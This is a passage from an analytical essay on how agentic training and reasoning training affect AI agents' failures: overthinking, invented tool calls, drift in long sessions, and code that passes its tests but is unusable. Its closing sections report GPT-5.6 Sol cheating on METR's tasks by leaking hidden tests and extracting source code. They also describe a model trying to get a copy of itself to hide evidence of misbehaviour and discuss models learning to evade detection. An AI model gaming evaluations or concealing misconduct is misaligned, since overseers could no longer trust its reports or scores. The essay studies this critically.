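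Mehta and colleagues then compared the two models' attempts at the same tasks, most of which only the trained model had solved. They found four recurring kinds of failure.

In some attempts, the model lost track of a requirement. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model wrote two functions correctly but put them in the wrong place, so 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put them where the instructions specified and passed every test.

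The original model also tested too narrowly. One task was to let a programming language accept default values in both named and unnamed functions. The model's code handled only unnamed functions, and all the tests it wrote covered only those. The trained model started from the example of a named function in the instructions, then looked for cases that might break its code.

In other attempts, the model broke something without detecting it. In one task, the original model had to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, and it succeeded partly by deleting two components it had been told to preserve, whereas the trained model first noted what it had to keep.

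The last kind of failure came from unchecked assumptions. On a two-dimensional physics problem, the original model assumed that one dimension was enough, then tested its program against data based on the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional answer, worked out which input would produce it, and checked whether its program gave that answer. This exposed an instability early enough to fix it.

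The trained model also took fewer steps. The median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. These medians include both failed and successful attempts, so they don't depend on which cases the researchers chose to read.

### Finishing work or learning something new

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of any field. The nearly complete failures support this conclusion, as do the training tasks, which included nothing on physics solvers or compression programs.

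The paired attempts are weaker evidence than they look. Even with two equally good models, luck would leave some tasks that only one of them solved, and the failed attempt at each would contain a mistake that the successful one avoided. It would help to look at the tasks that only the original model solved, or to count each kind of mistake across all failures before and after training.

But Together AI noticed similar habits in DeepSWE-Preview, which had started to think through edge cases and run a project's existing tests before submitting. Its reward was pass or fail, so these habits probably don't depend on partial credit or on Surge AI's tasks. Ritchie and colleagues also found more checking after training on office work.

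*Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), from Mercor, another company that sells training data, describes reinforcement learning on 1,928 expert-written tasks in consulting, banking and corporate law. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, improved from 16.1% to 27.3% on 480 new tasks of the same kind, and it also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its scores on graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam, which test knowledge directly, didn't change by more than the measurement error. The finishing explanation predicts this result, which is also another case of agentic training improving task performance without measurably changing reasoning scores.

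The original model solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, but it had only one attempt at each, so we don't know whether it could have completed the new tasks with enough tries. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model 64 attempts per question. Before reinforcement learning on search questions, the model solved 77 of 100 questions at least once when they needed two searches in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Afterwards it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. On mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, it gained three and lost three.

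Five gains against one loss is weak support for Zhai and colleagues' claim that agentic training creates new abilities, since mathematics shows nearly as much movement with no net change. Better evidence comes from the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, built from Kimi K2.5. During the model's reinforcement learning, both its average score and its best score from several attempts rose. If training had only made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do, the best-of-several score should have risen much less. Getting better at finishing tasks probably explains most of the gain in K2.7 Code, where the failures were so often close, but longer agentic training may well extend the range of tasks a model can do.

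### The missing comparison with reasoning training

The experiment did not include a copy of K2.7 Code that received the same amount of training on mathematics or short programs, so any further reinforcement learning might have produced some of the gain. Nvidia found with its Nemotron-Cascade models that a mathematics stage improved software repair, so reasoning training could plausibly also produce a gain as small as the one on SWE-bench Pro. Mathematics training seems less likely to teach a model to keep a website's components in place, but nobody has tested this.

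There was also only one training run, and every test that Surge AI ran itself was a single run.

Surge AI didn't train another copy on tasks collected automatically from public code, so the experiment can't show whether the expert tasks were worth their price. Surge AI sells tasks like these, which may explain why that comparison is missing but is no reason to doubt the scores.

### What it costs to add agentic skill

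Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI about the market for reinforcement learning environments and heard that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. At those prices, 1,700 tasks would cost $340,000 to $3.4 million. The upper figure is 0.34% of the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year.

Computing could cost less than the tasks. Even a full month on 64 processors would cost about $140,000, assuming a price of $3 per processor-hour. The company Mechanize gives a much higher usual figure of around $2,400 of computing per task, or $4.1 million for 1,700 tasks. That figure presumably describes developers who make far more than eight attempts at each task. A medium-sized company could afford either amount.

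Long training tasks can also be made more cheaply, without experts to write them. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) builds them from public code by linking up to five successive changes to the same feature. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, worked through these chains, starting each stage from the code it had produced in the previous one. It also graded the attempts by comparing them with what the human developers had done. GLM-4.6 was then trained to imitate its own best attempts, rather than those of a stronger model. Training on only 239 of them, averaging 116 tool calls each, raised its score on Toolathlon's long tool-use tasks by 47% relative to its starting score.

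Some of the improvement doesn't need training. Before its main runs, Mercor repaired its harness, for instance by installing missing software and fixing a tool that returned nothing when it succeeded. The repairs raised a smaller model's average reward from 22.7% to 28.7%, about as much as one pass of training would have.

Companies already do this commercially. Cursor gave Kimi K2.5 extra pretraining on code and large-scale reinforcement learning in copies of its own product. The model's score on Cursor's internal benchmark rose from 36.0% to 61.3%, and on Terminal-Bench from 47.3% to 61.7%. Cursor's effort was far bigger than training one adapter, and Moonshot's own choices about agentic training did not limit it.

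A developer who releases a strong reasoner's weights therefore can't expect it to stay a poor agent just because they left out the agentic training. Controlling the supply of commercial environments would slow others down only a little, since they can use public code instead. An adapter is also a separate file, so once one group has trained it, everyone else with the same base model can add the skill by downloading it.

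A model that has only solved reasoning problems may need more training than this. K2.7 Code could already use tools and often missed success by a single requirement, which made it easier to improve. DeepSWE-Preview started out less capable, and after many more attempts it still performed well below the best agents. This small amount of training was also not enough for the hardest tasks. After training on all 1,700 tasks, K2.7 Code still failed 61 of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 and 15 of the 20 in SWE-Marathon.

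## Agent failures that better reasoning does not repair

Some agent failures have become rarer as models have got better at mathematics. For example, o1 repeated failed commands far less than GPT-4 did. Other failures persist in models that reason very well, which suggests that reasoning training isn't enough to make a good agent. A few may even come from reasoning training. Agentic training won't necessarily fix the remaining failures, because both kinds of training usually reward only what a program can check.

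### Thinking instead of acting

An agent that doesn't know why a test fails can run it and read the error message, or it can try to work out the cause in its chain of thought. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) define overthinking as a model's habit of predicting what its environment would do instead of checking. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate about 3,900 trajectories for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10. The rating covered three patterns: planning at length without acting, issuing several dependent commands without waiting for results, and ending the task based on a prediction.

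Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Among the reasoning models, the share of issues solved fell by about 8 percentage points for each additional point of overthinking. That doesn't prove that overthinking causes failure, since smaller models overthink more and would solve fewer issues anyway.

A comparison within one model is more convincing. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 at low reasoning effort, where it solved 21.0% of the issues. When they made two attempts at each issue and kept the one with the lower overthinking score, the rate rose to 27.3%. Both attempts in each pair used the same model on the same issue, so the score does reflect some difference between good and bad attempts. This may partly be because an agent that quits early usually fails.

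It's less clear that reasoning training causes overthinking. DeepSeek's R1 overthought about as much as V3, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B had an overthinking score of 2.28, compared with 2.31 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. The clearest increase was in small models trained to imitate R1's reasoning, which averaged 6.7, compared with 5.0 for ordinary Qwen2.5 models. More thinking didn't make o1 worse either. At high effort it overthought slightly less than at low effort and solved 29.1% of the issues.

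Changing the interface helped o1 more than raising its reasoning effort. When o1 used OpenAI's built-in format for calling functions instead of writing its commands as text, its score at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.05. By the rough conversion used for DeepSeek's models, the format change would make o1's time horizon 2.5 times as long, whereas going from low to high effort would lengthen it by about 65%. OpenAI had presumably trained o1 to call functions in this format, so its score with the text interface may understate what it had learned about acting. But on BFCL's multi-turn tasks the same change raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement.

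All 19 models date from early 2025 or before, and agentic training seems to have helped since then. DeepSWE-Preview learned to think at length only on the hard steps, and K2.7 Code took fewer steps after Surge AI's training. But the problem hasn't gone away completely. DeepSeek-V3.2 rechecked its work excessively.

### Inventing tools

Reasoning training looks more harmful when a model should not act. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that require a particular tool, such as asking for the current time in a named village, but withheld that tool. In one version of the test, the model has no tools. In the other, it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both versions, the model should admit that it can't help. A second model counts how often the first instead invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one,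 which the researchers call tool hallucination.

Researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to use tools. The training differed only in whether the model had to think before each call. They then tried to repair the thinking copy by training it to prefer honest refusals when the needed tool was missing and correct calls when it was available.

| Model | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
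| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool training without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool training with thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, after the attempted repair | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, more than reinforcement learning in general, drives the increase in hallucination. In another experiment that supports this, reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools in the data, also made hallucination more common as training went on.

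However, the copy that thought before acting also improved much more at using tools, with its reward rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other copy. Per unit of reward gained, its hallucination rose only about twice as much as the other copy's, so some of the difference may come from that copy learning to call tools more readily. If the training tasks always supplied a suitable tool, calling one would always have been better than calling none.

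Results from newer models suggest that the effect isn't inevitable. With no tools available, turning on thinking raised the hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B, or by about four and eleven of the 296 requests. Even the higher rates are far below the older model's 34.8%, although Qwen3 models can reason at length. They still hallucinated often when given an irrelevant tool, and turning on thinking raised the smaller model's rate from 36.2% to 56.8% and the larger one's from 46.6% to 50.7%. Reasoning seems to increase hallucination by an amount that depends heavily on the rest of the training.

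In real work, a call to a tool that doesn't exist usually wastes only one step, because the harness returns an error. It's worse when a model also makes up the tool's output, as R1 sometimes did in METR's tests, because the model then gets no sign that the information is false. A developer could presumably include impossible requests in agentic training and reward the model for declining them. Telling the model not to use tools it didn't have barely helped, lowering its hallucination rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. The attempted repair erased about half of the model's gains from tool training, and the model still hallucinated more than the original.

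### Losing track over long sessions

In 2026, researchers gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors clearly rejected both resulting papers. The agents drifted from their instructions, tracked their resources poorly and failed to get out of dead ends. They also misjudged what publishable research requires and responded unimaginatively when the research design proved flawed. A second model in a different harness failed in the same ways.

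These agents could reason well enough to build everything the experiments needed, so more skill at short technical problems probably wouldn't have prevented their failures, though two papers are a small sample.

Agentic training might prevent some of these failures. A program can check whether the finished work still meets the original instructions and whether the agent stayed within its budget. K2.7 Code lost track of fewer requirements in the attempts that Surge AI examined. Zhao's experiments suggested that harnesses can also help by splitting a long task into shorter ones.

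Dead ends in research are harder to train on, because an agent may need days to discover that an approach doesn't work. Surge AI's training ran for 108 rounds. With six-day attempts, it would have taken 648 days, even if all the attempts in a round ran at once. At $2,000 per attempt, its roughly 13,800 attempts would have cost about $28 million. A developer would have to train on shorter projects and hope that the skill carries over.

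Results on long tasks also vary from one run to the next. Claude Opus 4.6's results varied in this way on more than half of METR's longest tasks. Training on whole tasks rewards consistency, but it helps only where a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't usable

METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed all of the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR reviewed 15 of the code changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

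Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar errors. These faults were about as common in the changes that had failed, so passing the tests was a poor indicator of the quality of the rest of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task originally took.

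The true share of usable changes could be as high as 18% and still leave a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of only 15. By the same rough conversion as before, a drop in the success rate from 38% to 18% would cut the time horizon to about a third. METR's standard horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about an hour, so on projects with such high standards it would have been 20 minutes or less.

In a larger study the next year, METR (2026) had four real maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review changes without knowing which came from AI. The AI changes were written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 for issues in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. Even after METR scaled the results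 to allow for this strictness, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI changes that passed.

Better reasoning doesn't seem to fix poor code quality. GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4 by 25 points in CAISI's mock mathematics competition, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. Code quality was the main improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic may have achieved with agentic training, training on human preferences, or both.

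METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review, and METR expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. Automatic rewards could also address some of them, since programs can check formatting and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Scoring how easy the code will be for the next developer to change is much harder.

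Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written to validate one particular change may reject correct solutions that work differently. This seemed rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue.

The gap may be wider for work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from capability scores instead of measuring them on METR's tasks, so some of the gap may come from the estimation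 method.

### Judgement without quick feedback

A maintainer can judge a code change in minutes, but it may take months to learn whether a research decision was right. METR has begun to test work of this kind. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) included open-ended research with a written report and a benchmark of conceptual argument. In the November tests by Kinniment and colleagues, models did not design any AI evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

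Training a model to score arguments wouldn't require tools or many steps. If experts scored a few thousand arguments, a developer could train the model against their scores, as with stored answers in mathematics. So the weakness isn't evidence of missing agentic training, and extensive training on mathematics has evidently not removed it. Models may instead need training on good human judgements, though these are expensive to collect and experts often disagree.

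Designing an evaluation is harder to reward, because researchers find out how useful it is only when they try to learn something from it. Reinforcement learning is also hard to apply to choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, because success is too vague or too slow to confirm. An agent could practise in thousands of software environments without getting a reward for choosing a question worth answering. More agentic training with automatic rewards may not repair this weakness either.

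Developers can replace the missing program with a language model that acts as a judge, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2's creative writing. METR suggested in 2025 that the gap between automatic and holistic scoring might close if such judges gave good enough rewards. The philosophy result is discouraging because a judge would have to do work like scoring an argument. Still, a judge that can usually tell which of two attempts is better would be useful even if it didn't match the best experts.

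The evidence on judgement is still thin. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Newsroom America article, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks but said a fuller understanding needs much more work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) provisionally answers no, based on early results from a new evaluation called InnovationEval. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. If so, both reasoning training and agentic training have sped up only part of what a researcher does.

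### Cheating on the test

An agent can also get a high score by cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

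The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate GPT-5.6, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and excluding the attempts with cheating removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour estimate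 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had already detected many cases of cheating. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article credited to Smith, says that METR measured a horizon of 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 under its usual rule and 13 hours when it allowed exploits. If those figures are right, the choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's horizon by a factor of 2.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by at least 24.

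Rewarding a model only for outcomes can encourage cheating, because the program that checks the result doesn't check how the model got it, and the problem is worse on hard tasks. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 5% of its training attempts, and 80% of those pass the check. If it solves 60% of its honest attempts at an easy task, cheats make up about 7% of the rewarded attempts. If it solves only 2% of its honest attempts at a hard task, they make up about two thirds, so training would mostly reinforce cheating. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the risk grows as developers move to longer tasks.

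Reasoning training also uses outcome rewards, but a model solving a mathematics problem without tools can't reach the program that grades it. An agent works on a computer that may contain the tests, the answers or a flaw in the scoring. Agentic training therefore gives a model more chances to learn to cheat, and better reasoning presumably helps it find them. METR's evaluation doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat, and METR thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat.

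Developers can fix leaky environments and penalise the cheating they find, but a penalty might teach a model to hide its cheating better. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught this fairly open behaviour and had not trained against the chain of thought, since such training would push a model to conceal its intentions. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because it might have learned to evade detection.

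Cheating also makes it harder to work out which training lengthened the time horizon. Comparing two models on the same tasks doesn't cancel out the error from cheating if one model cheats much more than the other. When agentic training raises a score, some of the gain could come from undetected exploits, particularly on benchmarks where nobody reads the trajectories.

### Which training the failures point to

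Overthinking and losing track of instructions are the clearest signs of missing agentic training. Practice with tools seems to have reduced both in open-weight models, and a program can check the results well enough to reward further improvement. Poor code quality is partly the same kind of failure, because agentic training should also reduce the faults that a program can check.

AI agents still choose poor research questions, score arguments badly and fail to abandon dead ends after days of work. Neither reasoning training nor agentic training has fixed these failures. Building more environments with automatic scoring may not fix them either, because the environments would have to reward the judgement that agents lack.

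Invented tool calls are the failure most likely to be caused by reasoning training itself, since they became more common even when a model had practised only mathematics. That evidence comes from a small model, and Qwen3's much lower rates suggest that other training can offset most of the harm when no tools are available. Cheating is hard to attribute to either kind of training. Both use rewards that encourage it, but the opportunity comes mainly from agentic training, so more agentic training could make cheating worse.
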